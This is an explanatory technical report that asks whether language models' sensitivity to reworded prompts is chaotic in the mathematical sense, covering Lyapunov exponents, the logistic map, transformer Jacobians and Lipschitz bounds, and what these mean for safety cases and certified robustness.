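# Is prompt sensitivity in language models chaotic, and does it matter for safety assurance?

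## What chaos is and how a language model writes text

A language model is a computer program that takes a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a long document, and continues it one small piece of text at a time. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter, such as a synonym, a stray space or a list with dashes instead of numbers. People often call this behaviour chaotic, and many of them mean only that it is erratic. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, however, chaos has a technical meaning that includes a specific claim about how fast small differences grow. Whether that meaning fits language models matters to anyone who has to vouch for a model's safety. The evidence for safety is usually a test on a sample of prompts and occasionally a proof about a set of them, and both depend heavily on how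 the model behaves on prompts that are nearly the same.

### What counts as chaos

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. Mathematicians call the resulting sequence of states an orbit. A chaotic system, as usually defined, meets four conditions. Its rule is deterministic, so the same state always has the same future. Its states stay within bounds. Its orbit never settles into repetition. Two orbits that start very close together move apart exponentially, on average, while they are still close.

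The first condition, determinism, surprises people who think chaos means randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains that the popular idea that chaos refutes determinism confuses determinism with predictability. The present can fully determine the future even if someone who knows the present to only ten decimal places cannot predict it.

The definition of chaos needs boundedness because exponential separation can also occur in predictable systems. Under the rule "multiply by 1.1", the gap between two positive starting numbers grows exponentially, by ten per cent a step, yet both numbers grow steadily towards infinity and are easy to forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos Definition Counterexamples* uses a rule of this kind to show that exponential separation alone is not enough. In a bounded system, separating orbits cannot keep moving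 apart indefinitely and have to fold back over one another, and this combination of stretching and folding produces the irregularity.

Beyond this point, definitions differ. The one mathematicians tend to favour, Robert Devaney's, has three conditions. Arbitrarily near every state lies another whose orbit eventually separates from the first state's orbit by some fixed distance; a single orbit comes arbitrarily close to every state; and there are repeating orbits arbitrarily near every state. (The first condition follows from the other two.) In *Defining Chaos*, Hunt and Ott (2015) object to requiring repeating orbits. If a chaotic system is combined with a clock whose cycle never quite falls into step with it, the combined system has no repeating orbits, so it fails Devaney's test even though the chaotic part is unchanged. Clark Robinson's version drops that requirement, but it also admits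 systems whose neighbouring orbits separate linearly, which hinders forecasting much less than the exponential separation that worried the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in the 1960s. Hunt and Ott instead propose measuring expansion entropy, which is roughly the rate at which the rule expands volumes within a region, minus the rate at which orbits leave that region. They count a system as chaotic in that region if the result is positive.

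There is still no consensus on the definition of chaos. Most scientists define it roughly as UC Santa Cruz's course notes *Lyapunov exponents* do, as bounded dynamics with at least one positive Lyapunov exponent. This report uses that definition, mainly because it includes the rate at which small differences grow. A small change can eventually make a big difference in many systems that nobody would call chaotic.

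### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states move apart. Write δ₀ for the initial difference between them and δ(t) for the difference after time t. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the definition as a double limit:

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln( δ(t) / δ₀ )

The initial difference must go to zero before time goes to infinity. If the limits were taken in the opposite order, a bounded system could never have a positive exponent, because δ(t) stops growing when it reaches the size of the system, while t keeps increasing.

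If λ is positive, a small difference grows roughly as δ₀ exp(λt), and it reaches a tolerance Δ after a time of about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln( Δ / δ₀ )

The logarithm is the discouraging part. Each further stretch of reliable prediction costs another division of the initial error by the same factor.

Both formulas apply only to very small differences, which many loose claims about chaos overlook. Larger differences grow unevenly, shrink in some regions, and finally level off, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent* describes. Valadão and colleagues point out that in turbulent air the exponent reflects the smallest and fastest eddies, so the formula for T gives no useful estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast the large ones. Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some systems with many scales of motion have a fixed forecast horizon that no improvement in the initial measurement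 can extend. This limit is worse for forecasting than a positive exponent and is a different phenomenon, though people call both the butterfly effect.

Irregular behaviour can also occur with a negative exponent. *Stable chaos* (Politi and Torcini, 2009) reviews chains of simple coupled units in which infinitesimal differences die away while finite differences spread along the chain. Such a chain eventually falls into a repeating cycle, but in some cases the time this takes grows exponentially with the chain's length, and with a hundred units it exceeds a human lifetime. The paper compares these chains with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few values, so two states cannot differ infinitesimally. A grid of N cells with B possible values each has only B^N states, so under any deterministic rule it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from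 there. Text is also made of discrete units, so it is an open question whether generated text can meet the standard definition of chaos at all.

### The logistic map

The standard simple example of chaos is a rule that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, applying the rule repeatedly gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and 0.0879, and no visible pattern appears however long the sequence continues.

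For a rule f that acts on a single number, the exponent is easy to compute. One step multiplies a tiny difference by the slope of f at the current point, so, as Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, derives from the chain rule, λ is the long-run average of the logarithms of those slopes:

λ = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) [ ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)| ]

The slope here is 4 − 8x. Along the orbit from 0.3, the first five stretching factors are 1.6, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. The third step pulls neighbouring orbits together because it starts at 0.5376, near the flat top of the curve. The product of the five factors is about 19.8, which is a geometric mean of 1.82 per step.

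Over a long run the average converges to 2 for almost every start, and a change of variable shows why. If we write x as sin²θ, then 4x(1−x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. The difference between two angles also doubles at each step, which is the stretching. The folding comes from the sine, which keeps x between 0 and 1 however large the angle gets. The exponent is ln 2, about 0.693.

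Suppose two starting points differ by 10⁻¹⁰. After n steps the difference is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰, which reaches order one when n is about 33. After that, knowing one orbit doesn't help predict the other. Knill gives a count of 53 steps for a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely therefore adds only about twenty steps. These counts are approximate because the stretching is uneven. The University of Victoria's *Ergodic Theory* plots the orbits of 0.8 and 0.80000001, which have separated completely after about 24 steps, whereas the formula would give 26 or 27.

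The same page goes on to something that gets much less attention in popular accounts. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a hundred bins and counts how often the first 100,000 points of the orbit from 0.3 land in each. The histogram is smooth, and almost any other start gives the same one in the long run, with the density

p(x) = 1 / ( π √(x(1−x)) )

By this formula, an orbit spends about 20 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20 per cent above 0.9, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. "Almost any" means that a starting point picked at random from the interval has probability zero of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, such as 0, which stays at 0, and 0.75, which stays at 0.75.

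So we can't predict where the orbit will be at step 1,000 from a start known to ten decimal places, but we can predict what fraction of a million steps it will spend below 0.1. Averages can be predictable even when single paths are not. Weather forecasters rely on a version of this when they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and report a 30 per cent chance of rain. However, changing the rule, unlike changing the starting point, can change the averages. With 3.83 in place of 4, almost every orbit settles into a cycle of three values, with quite different frequencies.

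### How a model turns a prompt into text

Before a language model processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every vector based on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

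To turn logits into probabilities, the program uses a setting called temperature, written T here. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 per cent. The top token's probability rises to 88 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55 per cent at temperature 2. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which is 1 in this case.

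The program then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. Otherwise, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below 0.705 gives the first token, one from there to about 0.965 gives the second, and anything higher gives the third. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model calculates new scores for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

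With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic this is a deterministic rule that works repeatedly on its own output, just as the logistic map does, and the resemblance is what makes the comparison with chaos tempting. One step of the loop has no counterpart in the map, though. In the map the whole of x goes into the next step, error included. In a language model a great mass of numbers collapses into the identity of one token, and if a small difference alters the scores without altering the winner, the text comes out exactly as before. (Most systems also keep earlier vectors in memory to save work, so a numerical difference can persist there unseen.)

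### Four kinds of small difference

A perturbation is any small change to a prompt, an internal state or a calculation. Four kinds come up in discussions of language models, and they are easy to confuse because each can change the model's answer.

Users encounter the kind of change that alters the prompt. The interesting cases are meaning-preserving changes, which alter the wording, spelling or format but leave the correct answer the same. These changes have a minimum size because a prompt can't change by less than one token, and a change that looks trivial on the page may not be small inside the model. For example, one extra space can make the tokenizer split a word differently, so the model starts from different vectors.

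Researchers can also add a tiny amount to some of the numbers in an internal vector while the model runs. These changes can be as small as the number format allows, so the mathematics of infinitesimal differences suits them far better than it suits edited text. They may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

Rounding error can make a model's scores differ in their last digits between two runs with the same prompt and settings. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model performs billions of such operations per token, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling.

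At any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can produce different text because the program randomly drew 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The runs differ because they received different inputs from outside, not because a small error grew. For systems with random driving, Hunt and Ott judge chaos by the response to one particular realisation of the randomness. For a language model, this means giving both runs the same sequence of draws and then seeing what a small change to the prompt or the arithmetic does. Even then, a tiny shift in the probabilities can switch the token if the draw lies right at the boundary between two tokens' shares.

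### Assurance

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system has some stated property, such as safety. In many safety-critical industries, its main product is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for a medical chatbot, the developer might claim that the chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose to a patient, break that claim into narrower ones about the model and the software around it, and attach evidence to each. Some of the evidence could be certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a given output. More often it is a sampling-based safety claim, in which the developer tests a sample of prompts and runs and infers how often the model fails. Such a proof covers every path within its set, whereas a failure rate is an average. As the logistic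 map shows, an average can be steady even when no single path is, provided the rule and the mix of starting points stay as they were in the test.

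## How a small change passes through a single prediction

A reworded prompt can change an answer only if the difference gets through the model's layers and alters the scores for the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer updates every token's vector twice. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. A feed-forward network, which handles each token's vector separately, then adds a correction of its own. Both updates have the form

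x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

where x is the vector, F is attention or the feed-forward network, and Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before F receives it. Engineers call the bare x the residual connection. It carries the old vector forward unchanged.

A very small perturbation δ to x changes the output by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. For one update, the chain rule gives J = I + J_F J_Norm, where the identity matrix I comes from the residual connection. The Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of these matrices. Slopes multiply in the same way in the logistic map, but a matrix can stretch perturbations in one direction and shrink them in another, so the effect depends on the perturbation's direction.

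### Which parts stretch and which shrink

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed these Jacobians for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a trained model with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the largest factor by which the feed-forward network can stretch a small perturbation exceeds 1 in every layer. The average factor by which it multiplies the squared length of a randomly oriented small perturbation exceeds 1 in all but the first few layers. They got qualitatively identical results on the larger Phi-4-mini.

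Attention is more complicated because a perturbation can also change which tokens it draws on. If X holds the token vectors, A the attention weights and W the fixed weights applied to the result, the output is AXW, and a small change δX alters it by

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W

The term with δX only averages the perturbations of different tokens, so any stretching in this term comes from W. The term with δA is nonlinear because the perturbation changes the attention weights, and the effect depends on which vectors gain weight. This term would vanish if every token put all its attention weight on a single token, but Jaca and colleagues found the weights well spread out. The largest stretch for attention as a whole exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

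Normalization works against this. For the common variant called RMSNorm, leaving out its learned weights, the Jacobian is

J_Norm = (1/s) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²), with s = ‖x‖/√D

where D is the number of components in the vector. The bracket removes whatever part of the perturbation points along x, and the factor 1/s rescales the rest. Take the two-component vector (3, 4), for which s is about 3.54. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the vector disappears, while one at right angles to it comes out with length 0.028. By the same formula normalization magnifies perturbations when s is below 1, so it shrinks them only once the vectors are large enough. The residual connection bypasses all this, and the part that normalization removed therefore survives in the running vector.

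### From the first layer to the last

To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues added small perturbations to one token's starting vector and tracked their size through the layers. The size rose quickly over the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and fell over the last ones. They interpret the plateau as the stage where the model mixes in context, and the late fall as the stage where its prediction becomes sharper.

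In the plateau, the perturbation's size scaled as its initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial perturbation about doubled the result. This confirms that the perturbations were small enough for Jacobians to describe them. It isn't evidence of chaos, since any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough change. Chaos would require the perturbation to grow exponentially with depth, but here it levelled off.

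The overall size of a small change can stay level even though attention and the feed-forward network can both stretch it, because each layer stretches changes most in only particular directions, and these don't line up from one layer to the next. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They compared the directions in which one layer's output varies most with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive, and found about as much overlap as between random directions.

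Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama, whose vectors have 4,096 components. Only about seven directions of perturbation effectively survived to the end. That number measures how concentrated the model's sensitivity is, not how strong, so the model could be very sensitive along those seven directions and barely sensitive along the rest. A perturbation in a random direction typically has only about 4 per cent of its length in any given seven-dimensional subspace. Tests with random perturbations may therefore badly understate the effect of a rewording that happens to perturb the model along those seven directions. However, they computed each Jacobian for a single token without context, so this evidence leaves out how perturbations pass from one token to another.

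Trained models also seem to resist many small perturbations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", in which a small change to a model's internal vector has little effect downstream. The resistance depends on the direction of the change and is stronger when more layers lie between the change and the point of measurement. This is the opposite of what we would expect if perturbations grew steadily with depth.

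*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) takes the internal vectors of one prompt after the first layer and gradually moves them towards those of another. For most of the way the output barely changes, and then it changes sharply at the boundary between two stable regions. The regions seem to correspond to differences in meaning, and their boundaries sharpen as training progresses or models get larger. In the logistic map, nearly every point has neighbours whose orbits soon separate from its own, whereas in a model with stable regions a small change matters mainly near a boundary. We don't know how often ordinary rewordings start near one.

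### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use the same calculus to explain why rewording matters. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that represent two wordings at some layer, and let π(y|h) be the probability the model then gives to the next token y. If the vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

ln π(y|h₁) − ln π(y|h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

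where g is the gradient of the log probability at h₀. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so, within the approximation,

|ln π(y|h₁) − ln π(y|h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is near zero, both wordings must give y almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 prompt templates that ask for the same thing in different words and layouts. They ran these on 11 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none larger than about 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the ARC Challenge science questions, the distance between rewordings rose from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient fell, but not fast enough to stop the bound from rising. They also trained an image classifier, which drew images of the same class closer together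 through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

The inequality holds to first order, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a large upper bound is compatible with no change at all. If the gradient has length 5 and the two vectors are 10 apart, the bound is 50, yet the first-order change is zero when the difference between the vectors is at right angles to the gradient. In high dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly at right angles. With 4,096 components, their cosine is typically about 1/64, so the change would typically be about 1/64 of the bound. Rewordings are not random directions, so estimating their effect requires knowing how closely they align with the gradient.

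The rise of the bound across layers is also hard to interpret. The quantity on the left is the same for a given pair of prompts whichever layer the calculation starts from, so the rise can't mean that this quantity is growing. Part of the rise may reflect where in the prompt the difference occurs. If h is the last token's vector, from which the model makes its prediction, then two prompts with the same ending start out with nearly the same h, however much they differ earlier. Four of the 12 templates end in "Answer:" and three in "A, B, C or D." For pairs that share an ending, the distance between their h vectors has to start near zero and grow as attention brings in the earlier differences.

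Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that the length of the vectors also grows by orders of magnitude with depth across 16 models from nine families. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured growth of about 32 per cent a layer over the first ten layers and 8 per cent a layer over most of the rest, which compounds to roughly a hundredfold. Two vectors of length 400 that point only 10 degrees apart are separated by a distance of about 70. The angle matters more than the distance because each block receives a normalized input and so responds far more to a vector's direction than to its size, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains.

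Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have done so for the language models, because some of those distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1. The contrast between clustering and dispersal therefore compares distances measured on different scales. This objection doesn't apply to the bound, because rescaling the vectors changes the gradient by the inverse factor and so doesn't change the product.

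The Taylor approximation also needs h₀ and h₁ to be close. Jaca and colleagues confirmed a proportional response for perturbations of less than a thousandth, but rewordings can't be made arbitrarily small. If two wordings lie on opposite sides of a boundary between stable regions, the gradient inside one region can be almost zero while the actual change is large, and the right-hand side then doesn't bound the change. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

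Their best evidence comes from overwriting the vector for one wording with the vector for another at a chosen layer. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and compared the result with the other wording's normal output. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without overwriting, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank in every model and dataset they tried.

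This shows that the overwritten vector carries much of the effect of wording, and more of it in later layers. Some effect is almost guaranteed, since the last token's vector after the final layer completely determines the scores. Overwriting every token's vector would have made the runs identical from that point on, so the remaining difference presumably comes from earlier tokens, which attention can still draw on. The test doesn't show that distance is the cause, because overwriting a vector removes both the length and the direction of the difference. A better test would hold the distance fixed and vary the direction.

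The comparison between kinds of edit is more reliable, since it compares distances in the same layer of the same model. In most cases typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a typo can break a word into quite different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. They also report that, within a model family, models with a larger average bound tend to give less consistent answers across templates, but each family has only two or three models.

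### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

Li and colleagues go further and call language models chaotic systems. They treat layers as time steps and define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" between layer m and layer n:

λ(m,n) = lim (δₘ → 0) (1/(n − m)) ln( ‖δₙ‖ / ‖δₘ‖ )

This is the ordinary definition without the infinite-time limit. They call it "quasi" because each layer applies a different function, the number of layers is fixed, and the vectors have thousands of components, which makes the choice of perturbation matter.

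In one experiment, researchers fed the Qwen model the sentence "Cats are animals", changed one component of one token's vector by 0.01 or by 1 per cent, and measured the effect on the next layer's output. They labelled each output component divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation, and convergent otherwise. Shallow layers were mostly convergent, while deep layers showed pronounced divergence.

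Jaca and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with early growth and late contraction. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different models and measure different things. But counting convergent components can miss growth in the total perturbation. Suppose a perturbation of 0.01 in one component changes all 5,120 components of the next layer's vector by 0.001 each. Every component counts as convergent, yet the total perturbation has grown about sevenfold. An example based on one sentence and a couple of chosen components is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole class of models.

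In the other experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5 per cent of the values in each layer's output to zero and gave the model 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 per cent. If the values follow a bell curve, the ones removed account for less than 1 per cent of a vector's length, so the model appears sensitive to a small change. This is not sensitivity to initial conditions, however, because the intervention repeats in all 40 layers and so alters the rule that produces each state from the last. A test for chaos perturbs the state once and then leaves the system alone. Even a stable system can end up in a different state if it is pushed at every step. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the error grew exponentially, added up gradually or came from a single layer.

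### Whether a few dozen layers can be chaotic

A Lyapunov exponent describes long-run behavior, but a single prediction in the models above passes through only a dozen to a few dozen layers. Each layer has its own weights, so Jaca and colleagues describe the passage through the layers as non-autonomous, meaning that the rule changes from step to step. (Their case for chaos rests mainly on how generated texts diverge over many tokens.) Exponents do exist for sequences of changing rules, but only if the sequence continues indefinitely, and a trained 28-layer model does not determine what a 29th layer would be.

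For a network with finitely many layers, one can compute a finite-time exponent, the average growth rate over those layers. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, use the concept in this way and stress that its value depends on the input. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) likewise separates the finite-time value, which it computes for the language model BERT among others, from the limit that characterizes a system as a whole. A finite-time exponent usefully summarizes total amplification, but a positive value doesn't establish chaos. Multiplying a perturbation by 1.1 at each of 28 layers enlarges it about 14 times and gives an exponent of 0.095. A single multiplication by 14.4, averaged over 28 steps, gives the same exponent without being chaotic.

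Boundedness is doubtful too. Normalization bounds the input to each block, but the running vector bypasses normalization. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) argues mathematically that in this design the vectors are generally unbounded and can grow exponentially across layers, even with the usual penalty on large weights. Tracking only the vectors' directions would restore boundedness, but the path would still be only a few dozen steps long, so it would make little sense to ask whether it ever repeats.

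The question of chaos becomes meaningful in looped language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compares small models trained from scratch with four passes through the loop. Models that normalized the state after each pass lost accuracy when the number of passes changed, while models that let the state grow, from a length of 366 to 1,772, kept their accuracy over a wider range of passes. The paper suggests that the growing state settles because each update is roughly the same size and so changes it proportionally less. If so, the repetition that could in principle produce chaos has a stabilizing effect in the models whose state grows.

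### Where the idea of an edge of chaos comes from

The habit of describing layers in the language of chaos goes back to a theory of untrained networks. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks with random weights and neither attention nor residual connections. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a tiny perturbation by

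χ₁ = σ_w² E[ φ′(√q* z)² ]

where σ_w² sets the spread of the weights, φ is the function that each unit applies to its input, q* is the mean square of those inputs once it has settled, and z is a standard normal random number. If χ₁ is below 1, all inputs converge as they pass through the layers, and the network is in its "ordered" phase. If χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs separate, which is the "chaotic" phase. In the limit of infinite depth the Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln χ₁, as *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) sets out. Poole and colleagues were careful about real networks, though, and called what happens at finite depth "transient chaos".

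The boundary where χ₁ equals 1, called the edge of chaos, matters for training. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that χ₁ also multiplies the gradients that training sends back through the layers, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the similarity between two inputs approaches its final value over about −1/ln χ₁ layers. This depth scale is 9.5 layers when χ₁ is 0.9 and becomes infinite at the edge. Networks much deeper than this scale failed to train on standard image tasks.

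These are averages over random networks, and a typical network can behave differently. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the example of layers that multiply a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but most networks shrink the distance, because 1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99. For one common type of network with N units per layer, the edge of chaos for a typical network therefore lies at a weight variance about 8/N higher than the edge calculated from averages.

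Even untrained transformers depart from this theory. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) finds that, with the usual normalization, their sensitivity grows as a power of depth, not exponentially. If a perturbation grows as Lᵖ over L layers, its Lyapunov exponent is p ln(L)/L, which tends to zero as L increases. So even an infinitely deep version would not have the positive exponent that chaos requires.

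Training also changes how perturbations pass through a network. Fernando and Guitchounts compared OLMo 3 before and after training. The sensitive directions of adjacent layers were mismatched even before training, but the untrained network passed on perturbations in about 326 effective directions and the trained one in about 42. Random networks also lack stable regions. So although the mathematics of multiplied Jacobians still applies to trained models, a developer can't use χ₁ for the starting weights to predict how sensitive the finished model will be to a reworded prompt.

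## Lipschitz bounds on how far the output can move

Experiments with perturbations only cover the perturbations somebody tried. A guarantee needs a limit that holds for all of them, and the usual one is the Lipschitz constant. For a function f, this is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 can't move the output by more than 0.3. For a differentiable function, L is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any direction at any input, so it is a worst case over directions and inputs together. Some functions have no such number. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the example of eˣ, whose slope grows without limit as x increases.

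The logistic map's slope stays between −4 and 4 while x is between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant on that interval is 4, twice its typical stretching factor. Over ten steps, the constant limits the growth of a tiny difference to about a millionfold, whereas a typical one grows about a thousandfold. If x could be any number, the slope would have no limit and the map would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

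### Why the bounds multiply

If a function with constant L₁ feeds into another with constant L₂, the combination has a constant of at most L₁L₂. Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers therefore gives a bound for the whole network. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) handles the residual connections in transformers with one more rule: if h has constant L, then x + h(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L.

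Suppose each layer adds a correction h(x) to its input x, and h has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each layer can then at most double the difference between two inputs, and a layer with h(x) = x does so because it returns 2x. Over 32 layers the bound is 2³², or about 4 billion, so a difference of one billionth in the starting vectors could in principle grow to about 4. If attention and the feed-forward network each add such a correction, there are 64 doublings and the bound is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

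The product of the layers' constants is usually higher than the network's true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first component of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A perturbation grows by the full product only if it lines up with the most stretched direction of every layer in turn, which the mismatch between adjacent layers in Llama, OLMo and Gemma makes unlikely. Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but Kim and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

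### Why attention has no finite constant

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token's vector is a single number. Token i's output is a weighted average of all N numbers x₁, …, x_N, with the weight on xⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ) for some fixed a. If xᵢ is 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the ordinary mean. The rate at which the output changes as xᵢ moves away from 0 is

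a Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the N numbers. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s, this comes to (2s² + 1)/3. It equals 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100. A slight nudge to the token at 0 tilts its attention towards one end, and the output swings faster the further apart the other two tokens are. Since s can be as large as we like, no constant covers every case.

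The softmax function, which turns scores into weights or probabilities, is not the cause. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2 under all the common distance measures, where many earlier papers had used 1. The proof adds up the sizes of one probability p's responses to each of the scores. The total is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2. At temperature T the constant becomes 1/(2T). So if no logit changes by more than 0.01, no token's probability can change by more than 0.005 at temperature 1, or 0.05 at temperature 0.1.

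Real attention scores come very close to this limit. Nair perturbed the scores inside two language models and found stretching factors of up to 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 in GPT-2. The unlimited stretching in attention comes from the step before softmax. That step computes each score as a product of two token vectors, and the slope of a product grows with the size of the vectors.

Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that scores each pair of tokens by the squared distance between them. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed number of tokens if the same weights transform both vectors in each comparison. The bound they proved on this constant still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N.

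### What holds for the inputs a model receives

Inside a trained model, the vectors that reach attention can't be arbitrarily large. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are only finitely many possible prompts, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Normalization also limits the vectors' length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what this gives. For n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, they showed that the kind of attention used to generate text satisfies

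L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix that computes the scores can stretch a vector, and ‖V‖ is the same quantity for the matrix applied to the mixed vectors. The formula covers one attention head. A layer has several heads in parallel, and its bound is the weighted sum of their bounds.

For long prompts the bound grows as √n, so a prompt four times as long has a bound twice as large. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs for which the stretching does grow at that rate, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. But part of it comes from adding up changes across tokens. Suppose every token puts all its attention on the first one, and V leaves vectors unchanged. Moving the first token's vector by 0.01 then moves all n outputs by 0.01 each, and the combined length of these changes is 0.01√n. The last token's output vector, which determines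 the next prediction, moves by only 0.01.

Another bound doesn't depend on prompt length, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²). The values that Castin and colleagues report for trained BERT and GPT-2 models imply an exponent of at least about 200, which puts the bound above 10⁸⁶.

They also measured the stretching on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, it grew only as about n^(1/4). In pretrained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages had larger token vectors even after normalization. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed, but it makes it risky to extrapolate from a hundred tokens to the many thousands in a long document.

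Normalization limits the input to attention, but it can also multiply small perturbations by 1/s, where s is the vector's size, and this factor grows without limit as s approaches zero. In practice, programmers add a small number ε under the square root that computes s, which caps the factor at 1/√ε, or 1,000 if ε is 10⁻⁶. A bound for all inputs has to allow for vectors near zero, even though real vectors may never come near it. With two normalizations in each of 32 layers, and corrections that otherwise have a constant of 1, the product is about 10¹⁹².

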